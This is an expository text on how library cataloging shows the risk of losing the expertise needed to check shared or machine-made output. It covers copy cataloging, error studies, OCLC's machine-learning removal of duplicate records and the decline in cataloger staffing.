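# Losing the expertise needed to check machine output: evidence from library cataloging

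## What catalogers do and what it takes to check their work

Library catalogers describe books and other items so that readers can find them, tell one edition from another and see what each is about. The structured description of an item is called its catalog record. A cataloger can write the record from the item itself or copy one that someone else has written. Libraries have copied each other's records for more than a century, and catalogers in a library that copies most of its records spend much of their time checking other people's work.

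Wherever machines or shared systems now do routine expert work, organizations keep people on to check the output. But those people learned to recognize mistakes, and stayed in practice, by doing the routine work themselves. Cataloging departments have faced this problem for generations, so their history can help show whether the checking stays reliable.

### What a record contains

*Understanding MARC*, a Library of Congress primer for librarians, divides a catalog record into four parts. For Jim Arnosky's picture book *Raccoons and Ripe Corn*, the first part, the description, gives the title, the author as the book names him, the edition, the New York publisher, the date (1987) and the length (25 pages). The second part is the access points, the names and titles under which a reader can look the book up, chiefly "Arnosky, Jim." The third is the subject heading, "Raccoons." The fourth is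 the call number, 599.74 ARN, which puts the book on the shelf beside others on the same topic. MARC is the coding system that the Library of Congress devised in the 1960s so that a computer could distinguish a title from a publisher. It also lets one library load a record that another library wrote.

Catalogers take most of the description straight from the item. Names need more thought, because books by or about the same person or body may use different forms of the name. If a cataloger sometimes enters "Getty Museum" and sometimes "J. Paul Getty Museum," a reader who searches for one will miss items entered under the other. Authority control means keeping one agreed form for each name, series or subject. Catalogers keep these forms in separate authority records. The Library of Congress's *Understanding MARC Authority Records* describes each record as having a heading, cross-references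 from other forms, and notes on where the information came from. The cross-references lead a reader who looks for Amandine Aurore Lucie Dupin to George Sand. The agreed form can differ from the one on the book. *Maxwell's Guide to Authority Work* gives the example of a 1982 programming book whose title page has "Henry Ledgard"; the cataloger enters "Ledgard, Henry F., 1943-" because that is the form in the authority file.

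Subject headings apply the same principle to topics. A book called *All About Felines* goes under "Cats," along with every other book about cats. The main list in American libraries is the Library of Congress Subject Headings (LCSH), which has been growing since 1898. *Basic Subject Cataloging Using LCSH* (2011), a training manual from the professional bodies ALCTS and the Program for Cooperative Cataloging, teaches catalogers to work out what an item is about and then translate the answer into terms from the list. Local rules narrow the choice further. Under Syracuse University's *Subject Heading* guidelines, catalogers look for a heading as specific as the whole book and ignore any topic that takes up 20% of it or less, so a heading can accurately describe part of a book and still be the wrong choice. According to the training manual, a cataloger's background knowledge and culture also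 affect the result.

### Original and copy cataloging

Original cataloging means making a record from the item itself, with no existing record to copy. The cataloger describes the book, settles the form of each name, decides what the book is about and assigns a classification number. Copy cataloging means finding a record made elsewhere, accepting or editing it, and adding it to the local catalog. According to the Library of Congress primer, copying saves work because one cataloger can compose a record and share it, instead of hundreds composing nearly identical ones. A shared record is one that many libraries copy from a common database. The largest such database is WorldCat, run by the cooperative OCLC. Elise Wong, a cataloger at Saint Mary's College of California, wrote in American Libraries' *Cataloging Then, Now, and Tomorrow* (2012) that "most of what we do is copy cataloging."

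Catalogers still have to make decisions when they copy a record, starting with whether it describes the book they have. OCLC's *When to Input a New Record* sets out the rules field by field. For example, a cataloger can use a record that lists 350 pages for a book with 352, but can't use a record for the second edition for a copy of the third. When in doubt, catalogers are supposed to use the existing record, because duplicates clutter the database.

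Some libraries split the work between two groups of staff. Under Duke University Libraries' *Copy Cataloging (Single Monographs)*, a copy cataloger processes a book only if its record meets a list of conditions, and sends everything else to a section for original cataloging. The division is sensible, but a copy cataloger could follow that list for years without having to decide what a book is about. In the opinion piece *Future catalogers*, Sherry Vellucci, a cataloging teacher, contrasted the professional cataloger's conceptual understanding with the training of "task-oriented" assistants. Vellucci offered no measurements and was defending the profession against outsourcing, but the Duke list suggests how such a gap in understanding could develop.

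### One record with three errors

Suppose a library buys the 1994 second edition of *The Brethren in Moravia*, a history of the sixteenth-century Hutterites. (The book and the record are invented.) A cataloger finds a shared record for the book that contains three mistakes.

| Part of the record | Shared record | Correct entry | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | The Brethern in Moravia | The Brethren in Moravia | Careful reading of the screen |
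| Date of second edition | 1984 | 1994 | The book in hand |
| Subject heading | Moravian Church | Hutterites | Some church history, and the subject rules |

Anyone who reads closely can catch the misspelled title, and so can a spelling checker. The misspelling matters because a reader who types "brethren" correctly may not find the book.

The date is harder to check because a second edition dated 1984 looks normal on the screen, so the cataloger has to open the book. If the dates differ, either somebody mistyped the year or the record correctly describes a different edition, and OCLC asks catalogers to work out which. They also have to know which date on the page counts. According to York University Libraries' *Copy or Original Cataloguing?*, a first edition of 2003 in its fourth printing of 2007 still matches a record dated 2003. Under a local guideline from the University of California,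 San Diego (UCSD, 2011), catalogers leave the record alone when the book's date is later than the record's, except in the sciences, where the data may have changed. A cataloger who didn't understand that this guideline is meant for reprints would leave 1984 in place without looking further.

The subject heading looks right because it is correctly spelled, it comes from the approved list, and the word "Moravia" is in the title. But the Hutterites and the Moravian Church are separate religious bodies with separate histories, and a person who doesn't know that has little reason to look it up. Routine checks are unlikely to catch the mistake. Duke's copy catalogers compare the title, edition, date and page count with the book, and for most books they also confirm that at least one Library of Congress subject heading is present, but they are not required to check that the heading fits. Tulane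 University's *LCSH Introduction*, drawn from notes for training copy catalogers, explains how to construct valid headings but not how to work out a book's topic. Once somebody had corrected the title and the date, the invented record could go through with the wrong subject.

A mix-up between two authors would be just as hard to notice. Suppose a book is by a historian named Peter Hale, but its record carries the authority heading for an economist of the same name. The name on the title page matches the heading, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error, and the book is listed among the economist's works. The notes in the authority record might settle the matter, but only if the cataloger suspected a mistake and read them.

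"Checking" is therefore several skills, and an organization can lose them separately. Catalogers stop comparing records with items when they no longer handle the items. Wong's library added 70,000 records for electronic books after a single purchase in 2008, and Wong describes a job that increasingly involves editing records in batches. An organization can lose its knowledge of a language or a field when one person retires. Catalogers' knowledge of the rules also goes out of date, even if they never stop working. Between February and April 2026, the Library of Congress revised dozens of its instruction sheets for subject headings after deciding to stop using form subdivisions, the endings that state what kind of work a book is. Verification capacity, meaning the ability of an organization's people to detect a specified kind of error without the machine's help, therefore varies with the kind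 of error, and a department that is good at detecting spelling errors may be unable to detect errors about church history.

### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about chemical plants, power stations and aircraft, is the best-known account of why such skills might disappear. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed that designers automate what they can and leave people the tasks the designers cannot think how to automate. In practice, the operator watches the automatic system and takes over when it fails.

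Both jobs require skills that operators used to get from running the plant by hand. Physical control skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may in effect be inexperienced. People can retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they acquire this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. They don't retain what they learn in a classroom unless they practice it. Yet the operator takes over only when something has gone wrong, when the work demands more skill than usual.

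Bainbridge therefore argued that the first people to monitor an automated system are former manual operators, "riding on their skills," and that later generations cannot be expected to have those skills. If that is right, the early results of automation will look better than the later ones. A library that moved its most experienced catalogers from writing records to reviewing them could have excellent reviewing for as long as those people stayed. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training. She suggested that operators take manual control for part of every shift or, if that isn't possible, practice on simulators.

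Bainbridge reported the generational point as a worry, without measurements to support it. Cataloging also differs from running a plant in ways that weaken parts of the argument. A cataloger needs no fine sense of timing and can stop to consult a reference work, and Bainbridge herself thought that people working without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. The cataloger also has the book itself as evidence independent of the record. The part about long-term knowledge still applies, but it fits the Hutterites and the rules for headings much better than the misspelled title.

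### Four ways to lose the ability to check

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer," and they include in this fading skills, excessive trust and beginners who never build a foundation. These are different problems, and evidence for one does not establish another. The wrong heading on *The Brethren in Moravia* could survive review because the cataloger has forgotten how to spot the error or never learned, because the colleague who knew how has retired, or because the cataloger knows how but trusted the machine's output.

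Forgetting, or deskilling, is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. To demonstrate it, a researcher has to test the same people without assistance before and after a period of assisted work, and compare them with colleagues who kept doing the work themselves. Without the comparison group, the researcher can't separate deskilling from the effects of other changes. For example, a cataloger who scores worse in 2026 than in 2020 may have lost skill at analyzing books, or may not have read the new instruction sheets.

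Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because people no longer do the tasks that taught it. A before-and-after test can't detect it, because these people never had the skill to lose. A study would instead need to compare people at the same stage of their careers who did and did not learn by doing the routine work. Ideally it would assign the training at random, since libraries that still give beginners original cataloging may also have better teachers. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual paper on medical training, adds a variant called mis-skilling, in which a learner acquires a flawed skill that appears sound. A novice who learned what a good heading looks like from faulty shared records would be an example.

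The number of experts can shrink while those who remain are as skilled as ever. Staff lists can reveal this decline, which skill tests miss, if they show who reads which languages, who knows which subjects and who is close to retirement. A headcount is not detailed enough, because a department of twenty may depend on one person for everything in Armenian.

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output, or missing what it fails to flag, because one relies on the machine. It can be tested by giving the same catalogers comparable books with and without a suggested record, and planting errors in some of the suggestions. If they choose the right heading unaided but accept a wrong one when it is suggested, they still have the skill and are not using it. More training might then help less than having them choose a heading before they see the suggestion. Mitchell and colleagues cite research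 on anchoring, which found that people agree with an AI system's decision more often if they see it before forming their own.

The error rate of the finished catalog does not show which of these explanations is correct. Asking the checkers how well they are doing is not enough either. Tsim and colleagues cite work in which people became less accurate at spotting AI errors as they relied on AI more, but their confidence did not change.

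### Why cataloging is a useful case

Few occupations have written down as much of what their experts know as cataloging has. The Library of Congress began its subject manual as a guide for its own staff and published a preliminary edition in 1984. According to the Library's *About the Files*, it later added practices that had been part of an "oral tradition." When a rule is written down, two reviewers can agree that a record breaks it, and researchers have published counts of such violations for decades. Subject analysis still requires some judgment, so some of the disagreements they find will not be errors.

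The comparison with AI is limited because people made the shared records, including those on the catalog cards that the Library of Congress began distributing in 1902. Copying took practice away from many catalogers and concentrated it in a few, but someone still opened the book and decided what it was about. A library whose own staff could no longer judge a heading could, in principle, ask the library that had made the record. Software that assigns headings can remove even the person who makes the original record, as the later history of medical indexing shows.

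## How shared records are copied, and how their errors are caught or missed

### From printed cards to WorldCat

After the Library of Congress began distributing printed cards early in the twentieth century, a library could order the cards for a new book instead of writing its own. If a cataloger corrected a mistake on a card in ink, the mistake remained on the copies that other libraries had bought.

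Copying moved to computers in the 1960s and 1970s. Between November 1966 and June 1967, the Library of Congress sent sixteen libraries magnetic tapes with MARC records for about 16,000 titles, to test whether the format was practical. OCLC, which a group of Ohio colleges founded in 1967, loaded such records into a database, later named WorldCat, that its members could search online from 1971. Members added their own records for books that the Library of Congress had not cataloged. Mistakes could now come from any member, but one correction to the database could help every library that copied the record afterwards.

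### Copying a record, step by step

The shared record for *The Brethren in Moravia*, the invented history of the Hutterites, has a misspelled title, a wrong date and a wrong subject heading. A cataloger with the book on the desk begins by searching WorldCat. In slides for its June 2025 meeting for catalogers, OCLC (2025) recommended an old method called the derived search, which uses three letters from the first word of the title, two each from the second and third, and one from the fourth. Without the initial "The," the search for this book is "bre,in,mo". It finds the record even though the title is misspelled "Brethern", because the first three letters are correct. If the typo were in those letters, the search would miss the record, and the cataloger might create a duplicate.

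When a search finds several records for the same book, the cataloger has to choose one, and the codes in the records are not always a good guide. According to OCLC, the code M shows only that a record arrived through an automated process from certain libraries, though it looks as if it stands for a minimal record. If WorldCat has both a correct and an incorrect record for an edition, a cataloger who picks the correct one gets a good local record, but the incorrect one stays in WorldCat for the next library to find. The Orbis Cascade Alliance, a library consortium, strongly encourages members who notice duplicates to merge them if OCLC has authorized them to, and otherwise to report them.

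The cataloger then compares the record with the book. This is the best chance to catch the wrong date, since it may be the only time anyone looks at the two together. How carefully people compare them depends on the library. *The Effectiveness of Copy Cataloging at Eliminating Typographical Errors* (2004), by the librarian Jeffrey Beall and the mathematician Karen Kafadar, explains that some libraries do little or no checking, and some accept every Library of Congress record unchanged but check records from elsewhere. Policies can differ even within one catalog. *The Craft of Local Practice* (Jansen, 2003) describes a public library in Stockton, California, whose staff checked virtually every heading against the authority file. It shared its catalog with a small library that had no trained cataloger and loaded records with little editing.

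Finally, the cataloger attaches the library's holdings by adding its code to WorldCat's list of libraries that own the book, and loads a copy of the record into the local catalog. The codes show only who owns the book, so a long list can make a record look better tested than it is. Beall and Kafadar found that some libraries on these lists had obtained their records from another source instead of using the one in WorldCat.

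The cataloger's corrections are now in the local copy. To correct WorldCat as well, the cataloger must change the shared record, if authorized, or report the error to OCLC. This extra work does not benefit the library's own readers, whose catalog is already right, and many corrections are made only in the local copy.

Corrections to a shared record can also fail to reach libraries that have already copied it. If OCLC fixes the heading on *The Brethren in Moravia* next year, a library that copied the record this year keeps the old heading unless it has arranged to receive updates. *OCLC Daily Bib Updates*, from WRLC, a consortium of research libraries in Washington, describes a daily import of changed records, each labeled as updated or merged. In *Implementing AI to further scale and accelerate WorldCat de-duplication*, OCLC (2025) recommended that libraries not using its own management system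 turn on such updates.

### What the error studies counted

In an early count of errors in shared records, Cynthia Ryans examined the first 700 book records from other OCLC members that Kent State University in Ohio used after September 1, 1975. Ryans reported in 1978 that 60% needed no changes. Of the 283 records with errors, 160 had only one. According to Randall (1999), who reviewed earlier work on misspelling, Ryans checked the records against three standards: the Anglo-American cataloging rules, an international standard for laying out a description, and OCLC's input standards. Randall says Ryans attributed most of the errors to "simple carelessness." The count included missing, incomplete and incorrect subject headings. But a reviewer can't learn what a book is about from any of the three standards, so a valid heading for the wrong topic could have passed.

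Three decades later, *Scrutinizing Cataloging Copy* (Banks, 2007) examines whether copied records were still as good. Banks, a librarian at Southeast Missouri State University, took a random sample of 397 book records that had passed through the department with the books in 2006 and recorded what the library had changed or added. The sample excluded records made by the Library of Congress. Even among 93 records from national libraries and other trusted sources, 67 needed editing. Banks compared the results with Ryans's and with a repeat of Ryans's study at the State University of New York at Albany, where 43% of 1,017 records needed revision.

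| Part of the record | Kent State, from 1975 | Albany, 1979–80 | SEMO, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place, publisher and date | 4.4% | 6.3% | almost 37% |
| Physical description | 15.9% | 5.7% | 19% |
| Series | 7.9% | 0.3% (typos only) | 24.4% |
| Subject headings | 12.6% | 22.4% | 1.5% (missing headings only) |

These percentages are the share of records each library edited, and much of the difference between them comes from what the libraries chose to edit. SEMO's changes to publication details included adding or deleting a copyright symbol, which would matter to few readers. Banks concluded that SEMO did more editing than the earlier libraries but that there was no way to tell whether the records had become worse. SEMO may have had stricter rules, or the records may have become worse because libraries had moved some cataloging to clerical staff.

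The row for subject headings is the most misleading. Banks had no access to most of the changes SEMO made to headings, so he counted a record as needing subject heading work only when it had no Library of Congress heading at all. The record that puts a Hutterite history under "Moravian Church" would have counted as needing no work. SEMO's most common task was developing or changing the Dewey classification number, which almost half the records needed. More than a quarter had no Dewey number. Somebody at SEMO had to decide what each of those books was about before supplying one, though the omission is not exactly an error, since a library that uses another classification can do without it.

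Beall and Kafadar tested how often libraries correct typos in the records they copy. They took 100 typos at random from a published list of more than a thousand, twenty from each of five frequency levels, and searched WorldCat for a record containing each one. They used only records held by at least ten libraries. For each record, they checked the catalogs of five of those libraries, comparing record numbers to confirm that each had copied the faulty record. The libraries had corrected 179 of the 500 local copies, or 35.8%, including about 40% of the more common typos and 30% of the rarer ones. The number of libraries that had corrected a given record ranged from all five, for one containing "commision", to none, for one with "Phillipines" in a subject heading.

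The 35.8% is an unreliable estimate of the proportion of all typos that copy catalogers catch. Beall and Kafadar's search would have missed any typo that somebody had reported and OCLC had fixed, so their sample probably contains more than its share of typos that are hard to notice. Some of the libraries may also have made their corrections years after copying the record, during a general cleanup. But the sample does show how often a correction failed to reach the shared record. According to the study's appendix, at least one of the five libraries had corrected its own copy in 77 of the 100 cases, and WorldCat still had the typo in every case. David Bade, whose 2002 book on errors in shared catalogs Beall and Kafadar quote, called this kind of local editing "the exact opposite of how shared databases should function."

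Typos are also among the easiest errors to find. Libraries probably do no better with wrong headings than with typos such as "Phillipines," but none of these studies tested that. Beall and Kafadar suggested that later researchers compare typos with errors in subject analysis.

### The case for sharing

None of the studies compared the shared records with records that the same libraries would have written alone. A library that catalogs every book from scratch also makes typos and guesses subjects wrongly, and no other library can notice those errors. An error rate of 40% or more is therefore not by itself an argument against copying.

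Copying also saves a lot of work. In slides for a February 2025 meeting, OCLC (2025) said that original cataloging takes an average of 40 minutes per record and copying takes 20. It didn't explain how it got these figures, which it gave while presenting a tool meant to speed up subject analysis. If they are roughly right, a hundred libraries that each catalog the same book from scratch spend about 67 hours on it, compared with about 34 hours if one library writes the record and the other 99 copy it. Nearly all of the 34 hours go to searching, checking and editing in the libraries that copy, so a manager who wants larger savings has to cut that work.

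Sharing gives some libraries records they could not have produced themselves. Jansen's library bought books in eight languages besides English, but its catalogers spoke only English. It paid a contractor to catalog the Spanish, Chinese and Vietnamese books. Titles in Khmer, Lao and Thai went into the collection uncataloged, partly because the computer system could not handle the scripts. The staff couldn't fully check the contractor's records for the Vietnamese books, but those records were better than none. Jansen spot-checked the contractor's work against the library's guidelines, but pointed out that a library with the time and skill to examine the records closely might as well do the cataloging itself.

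Sharing gives libraries a reason to follow common standards, since a record made under one library's private rules is of little use to another. It also exposes each cataloger's work to other catalogers. Hafter studied this effect in *Born-Again Cataloging in the Online Networks* (1986), mainly through 68 interviews with catalogers, administrators and the quality-control staff of OCLC and two similar networks. Catalogers worked alone and rarely met the people who used their catalogs, so they depended on other catalogers for recognition. Those at Berkeley regretted that the library removed their initials from records before sending them to the network. Others took criticism hard, and some compiled thick files of documents to defend records that had drawn error reports. One network sent its quality-control staff to biofeedback classes to relieve the stress of dealing with these catalogers.

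Hafter's interviews are good evidence that some catalogers cared what their peers thought of their records, but Hafter did not measure whether this improved the records.

### Do many users make a record reliable?

A mistake in a record may go unnoticed or uncorrected even if a hundred libraries copy the record. The following calculation is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented.

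Suppose that n libraries copy a record with an error in one field. Each library inspects the field with probability r. If it inspects the field, it notices the error with probability d. If it notices the error, it reports it with probability c, and OCLC then corrects the shared record. The chance that any one library brings about a correction is therefore r × d × c. If the libraries act independently, the chance that the error survives all n of them is

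(1 − rdc)^n

Suppose 100 libraries copy the record, with r = 0.2, d = 0.5 and c = 0.1. Each library then has a 1% chance of getting the error corrected, so the error survives with probability 0.99^100, or 37%. If the error is harder to see, like the wrong heading on *The Brethren in Moravia*, and d is only 0.1, the chance of survival rises to 82%. The chance of correction reaches 50% after 69 libraries have copied the record for the easier error, and after about 350 for the harder one. When only ten libraries own the book, the two errors survive with probabilities of 90% and 98%.

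If every library that noticed the easier error reported it, the error would survive a hundred copies only about once in 38,000 cases. In the example, though, nine out of ten libraries that notice the error fix only their own copy or do nothing, so other libraries don't benefit.

Beall and Kafadar's results give a rough idea of r × d for typos, since a library that corrected its copy must have both checked the record and noticed the typo. Their figure of 36% is much higher than the 10% in the example, even though their sample favored typos that people tend to miss. But the study can't be used to estimate c, because the sample contained only typos that were still in WorldCat, and we don't know how many others librarians had reported.

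Libraries don't check records independently of one another, although the formula assumes they do. The libraries in Hafter's study kept "white lists" of institutions whose records they accepted with little or no revision, and most of the catalogers were confident that other libraries' lists contained the same names. A record from a listed institution may have hundreds of users, hardly any of whom check it. Suppose all hundred libraries inspect the field in the same one record out of five and none inspect it in the rest, instead of each library independently inspecting it 20% of the time. The average inspection rate is the same, but the easier error now survives 80% of the time instead of 37%.

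The trust behind such lists is not always justified. Banks cites a 1991 study in which Janet McCue and two colleagues found typographical errors, mostly in punctuation, in 56 of 80 records. They found no significant difference between records from the Library of Congress and those from nine of the best libraries in another network. A library would therefore have had little reason to check one group's records and accept the other's unchecked.

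Libraries also tend to miss the same errors. If they train copy catalogers with similar checklists that require a valid heading but not a fitting one, having another hundred libraries check the record does little good. More libraries also help little when few catalogers can read the book's language. Even a knowledgeable cataloger sees the existing heading before thinking of another, and may accept it for that reason. Beall and Kafadar's appendix shows a trace of this pattern. If every library had had the same 35.8% chance of correcting every typo, about 11 of the 100 typos would have survived in all five libraries, but 23 did. Some typos are evidently much harder to notice than others, or occur in records that libraries seldom check.

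Finally, a few people may do most of the reporting. Suppose ten of the hundred libraries report every error they notice and the other ninety never report anything. The average value of c is still 0.1, and the easier error survives 35% of the time, about the same as before. But if the catalogers at those ten libraries retire and their replacements don't report errors, the error always survives, even though nothing has changed at the other ninety libraries, which may not know they were depending on those ten people.

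### Who corrects the shared record

In OCLC's early years, only OCLC's staff could correct a record once other libraries had used it, so a library that found an error in another member's record usually had to report it and wait. Libraries reported suspected duplicates on paper slips, each with a cataloger's reasons. In *Scaling de-duplication in WorldCat*, Rajapatirana (2025) remembers sorting thousands of these slips into cabinets by type of material. When the cabinets overflowed, the staff put the slips in drawers meant for pens and notepads.

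In December 1983 OCLC began Project Enhance, which let twenty libraries, chosen for their good reputations, correct records in the database themselves. According to Hafter, OCLC's regional networks also used error reports to find talented catalogers. They checked whether a report was right, looked at the records that the reporter had made, and invited the best people to join their committees. Catalogers could therefore benefit from reporting errors. A few reported errors at rival institutions to make them look bad, though the networks' staff considered this rare.

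Members can now report errors by email, through an online form or from within OCLC's cataloging software. OCLC (2026) stated in slides for its February 2026 meeting that its quality staff had resolved more than 17,000 member requests and merged more than 41,000 duplicate records by hand since July 2025. It did not estimate how many errors catalogers notice but don't report, so readers can't judge whether 17,000 is a large number.

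Members can also merge duplicates themselves after training. At the February 2025 meeting, Latifa Baali, a librarian at the American University of Sharjah, described how a group of Arabic catalogers learned to merge them. They attended five one-hour webinars, practiced on common exercises, and then reviewed batches of suspected duplicates and sent their decisions to an OCLC reviewer for comment and approval. This is a good way to teach the skill, because learners decide real cases and find out whether they were right. It is also slow, and few libraries take part. The Orbis Cascade Alliance had three members active in the program in early 2020.

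### Removing duplicates by machine

Software that merges duplicate records can leave two records for the same edition, which wastes catalogers' time and splits the list of libraries that own the book. It can also merge records for different editions, so that a reader who requests the second edition may receive the first. A stricter test for duplicates reduces wrong merges but leaves more duplicates. California Digital Library's *2025 Matching Algorithms Task Force Report* (2025) compared several methods of matching records and started from the premise that no single benchmark suits every use.

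WorldCat has two records for *The Brethren in Moravia*, one for a second edition dated 1984 and one for a second edition dated 1994. They are duplicates if 1984 is a typing error, but not if the publisher really issued a version that year. The records could look exactly the same either way, so somebody would have to find the books to settle the question.

OCLC's older software, Duplicate Detection and Resolution, runs continuously on new and changed records, comparing them by rules that OCLC staff write and revise. In early 2022 OCLC began developing a machine-learning model, which learns from examples that people have labeled. According to a 2023 blog post by Jenny Toves, a technical manager at OCLC, catalogers saw two records side by side, with matching fields in green and differing fields in yellow, and answered yes, no or unsure when asked whether both described the same thing. In *Leveraging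 machine learning technology as part of ongoing WorldCat quality measures*, OCLC (2023) reported that 336 people labeled more than 34,000 possible duplicates in four and a half months. The labeling tool held only 20,000 pairs, so the larger figure evidently includes repeated reviews of the same pair.

When more than one person reviewed a pair of records, they agreed over 95% of the time. This agreement shows that most of the pairs were clear to people, but not that the model was "on par with humans," as Toves concluded. To compare the model with people, OCLC would need to report how often the model's answers differed from the reviewers', and Toves gave no such figure. The reviewers were also judging pairs that the model had already classified as duplicates, so they could catch wrong merges but not duplicates that the model had missed. Because they compared records only with each other, they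 could not have detected a mistake about a book that appeared in both records.

The first model removed about 5.4 million duplicate records for printed books in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. OCLC then built a second version for all languages and formats and asked 17 libraries to test it. Baali reviewed 25 pairs of Arabic records and judged every one a duplicate. According to OCLC, one of the other testers considered a pair duplicates but wanted a person to verify it, and another did not trust a sparse record for a popular work that publishers had issued "a zillion times." In response, OCLC made the model more conservative and excluded records in which slight differences might matter.

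The second version began with English printed books in February 2025, and OCLC completed its first run across all of WorldCat that November. It removed more than 9.7 million duplicates in 2025. In February 2026, OCLC reported that machine learning had removed 15.2 million duplicates over three years and the older software 17 million. A few days earlier, OCLC had corrected its count of records merged by machine learning in the second half of 2025 from 10,513,886 to 6,195,872, after a colleague of James found a spreadsheet error (James, 2026, *Report from the OCLC representative*).

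These totals do not show how many of the merges were wrong. Some certainly were, because OCLC changed the model after members complained. It raised the score required for a merge when two records differed only in author or had slightly different titles. It also tightened the matching of volume numbers, after the model had merged nearly identical records for different volumes of a series. OCLC acknowledged that real use had "surfaced issues we couldn't see in the training data alone," and said it now combines the model with expert review. In May 2026 it held an online session, announced in OCLC's *AskQC office hours* (2026), on common concerns about merging and on how catalogers can show in a record that an item is unique.

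Neither the model nor the older software merges records for rare books, where small differences between printings can matter. OCLC also leaves complicated cases to its staff and trained members. This is sensible, but it is the arrangement that worried Bainbridge. A cataloger who learns to merge records today still practices on ordinary duplicates, as Baali did. If OCLC's software eventually removes nearly all of those, its trainers will have to save some old ones for beginners to work on.

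OCLC can undo a wrong merge, but a cataloger has to notice the problem first. When OCLC merges records, it keeps the numbers of the deleted ones in field 019 of the surviving record, so a cataloger who finds a strange detail can see whether a merge might be responsible and report it. OCLC's staff can then look up the history and restore the lost record. After a wrong merge of two editions, however, the surviving record may accurately describe one of them, and a library that owns the other will probably discover the mistake only if somebody compares the book with the record.

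## Who becomes a cataloger: hiring, retirement and training

A library loses cataloging expertise when its expert catalogers retire, resign or move to other work faster than it hires and trains replacements. The loss can go unnoticed for years, because new books keep reaching the catalog as long as somebody can copy a record. It is easier to see in staff figures for North American research libraries. The university libraries in this group lost a quarter of their professional catalogers during the 1990s. They also gave more of the cataloging to support staff, whom the figures mostly leave out.

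### How many catalogers are left

Most of the numbers come from the librarian Stanley Wilder, who analyzed staff data from the Association of Research Libraries (ARL), a group of large research libraries in the United States and Canada. Howley's *Change and Adaptation in the Technical Services* quotes Wilder's finding that ARL's university libraries had 302 fewer catalogers in 1998 than in 1990, a drop of 25%. That implies about 1,200 catalogers in 1990 and 900 in 1998, a loss of roughly 3.5% a year.

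Leysen and Boydston's *Supply and Demand for Catalogers* (2005) cites Wilder's finding that the number of newly hired catalogers fell 46% between 1983 and 2000. Wilder also speculated that a third of the catalogers working in 2000 would retire by 2010. In the fall of 2003, Leysen and Boydston surveyed heads of cataloging at American ARL libraries, who reported that the number of professional catalogers was steady or falling and expected about a third of them to retire within a decade.

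Catalogers fell from 26% of ARL libraries' new professional hires in 1986 to 8% in 2015. The decline had leveled off by 2015, when catalogers also made up 8% of existing professional staff. In earlier years, their share of hires had always been smaller than their share of staff.

Libraries were replacing every cataloger who left only if catalogers were leaving no faster than other librarians. They were probably leaving faster, since 30% of them were 60 or older and 13% were at least 65. Suppose a group of libraries employs 10,000 librarians, 800 of them catalogers, and hires 500 people a year, of whom 8%, or 40, are catalogers. If 5% of the catalogers leave each year, the 40 new hires exactly replace them. If 8% leave because so many have reached retirement age, the libraries lose 64 and end the year with 24 fewer. Anyone who was 60 in 2015 is now about 71, so most of that 30% have probably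 retired, but we can't tell from the 2015 figures whether libraries replaced them.

The Library of Congress, whose records many other libraries copy, also lost staff. In 2014 its employees' union reported that the number of cataloging and acquisitions librarians had fallen by nearly 50% in ten years, according to Roll Call's *Union Finds Decrease in Library of Congress Staff*. Because this group includes the people who buy books as well as catalogers, we can't conclude that half the catalogers had gone. The Library agreed that its staff had shrunk, largely through attrition and early retirement, and attributed the drop in this group to new technology and a reorganization that merged two directorates. James Billington, who ran the Library, also told a Senate subcommittee in April 2014 of "growing knowledge gaps."

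The Library had plenty of warning. Leysen and Boydston cite a speaker at a 2003 conference who said that more than half of the Library's catalogers were already eligible to retire and that almost 80% of its cataloging support staff were over 50.

### Why libraries hired fewer

Wilder (2014), in *Demographic trends affecting professional technical services staffing in ARL libraries*, named a long drop in hiring and unusually high retirement as two possible causes of the decline. The drop in hiring seems more basic, because a retirement shrinks the pool only if the library leaves the job unfilled. A department that hires few beginners also gets older every year, so some of the aging resulted from the hiring policy.

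Shared records allowed libraries to manage without replacing catalogers who left. Howley thought libraries could manage with so many fewer catalogers only because standardization and better technology had greatly reduced the original cataloging each library had to do. But libraries had already been copying records for decades, so shared records alone do not explain why a quarter of the jobs disappeared in the 1990s.

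Howley also lists shrinking budgets, the habit of delegating professional work to support staff, and an effort to redefine the professional cataloger as a manager. Budgets mattered, but according to Wilder's figures, research libraries' hiring of "functional specialists," people without library degrees who worked in areas such as computer systems and personnel, rose by 523% between 1983 and 2000. The increase probably started from a small number, but it suggests that libraries were moving money to other kinds of expertise. Howley thought Wilder was probably right to describe a broader shift in priorities.

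Digital collections gave libraries a reason to hire systems staff instead of catalogers, but they also created more material to describe. Howley found that the amount of material to be cataloged had not fallen and that demand for access to maps, recordings, government documents and electronic resources was growing.

Leysen and Boydston argue that the drop in hiring also led fewer students to study cataloging, and that library schools responded by cutting courses. One study they cite found that advertised cataloging positions fell by more than 10% between 1988 and 1996. Yet reports of too few applicants, and of weaker ones, go back to the late 1970s. Leysen and Boydston found little evidence that libraries responded to these shortages by hiring more catalogers. A library that can't find a suitable applicant can instead train its existing support staff.

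### Support staff take over the cataloging

Support staff hold jobs that do not require a master's degree in library science, though many of them have one. In the 1970s and 1980s they mainly copied records, while professional catalogers wrote new ones. By the mid-1990s this division had largely disappeared. Mohr and Schuneman (1997), in *Changing Roles*, asked the heads of cataloging at ARL libraries who wrote new records. In 64 of the 83 libraries that responded, support staff wrote at least some of them.

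Mohr and Schuneman compared their results with earlier surveys by Patricia Eskoz and by Larry Oberg and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of libraries in which support staff did each kind of original work.

| Survey | Describing the item | Assigning subject headings |
|---|---|---|
| Eskoz, 1983–84 | 30% | 27.5% |
| Eskoz, 1986–87 | 35% | 35% |
| Oberg and colleagues, 1990 | 51% | 36% |
| Mohr and Schuneman, 1995 | 74.7% | 49.4% |

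The trend is clear, but the size of the increase is uncertain because the surveys differ. Eskoz surveyed academic libraries of many sizes, not just ARL members. Oberg and colleagues asked about tasks that support staff did regularly, while Mohr and Schuneman counted any involvement.

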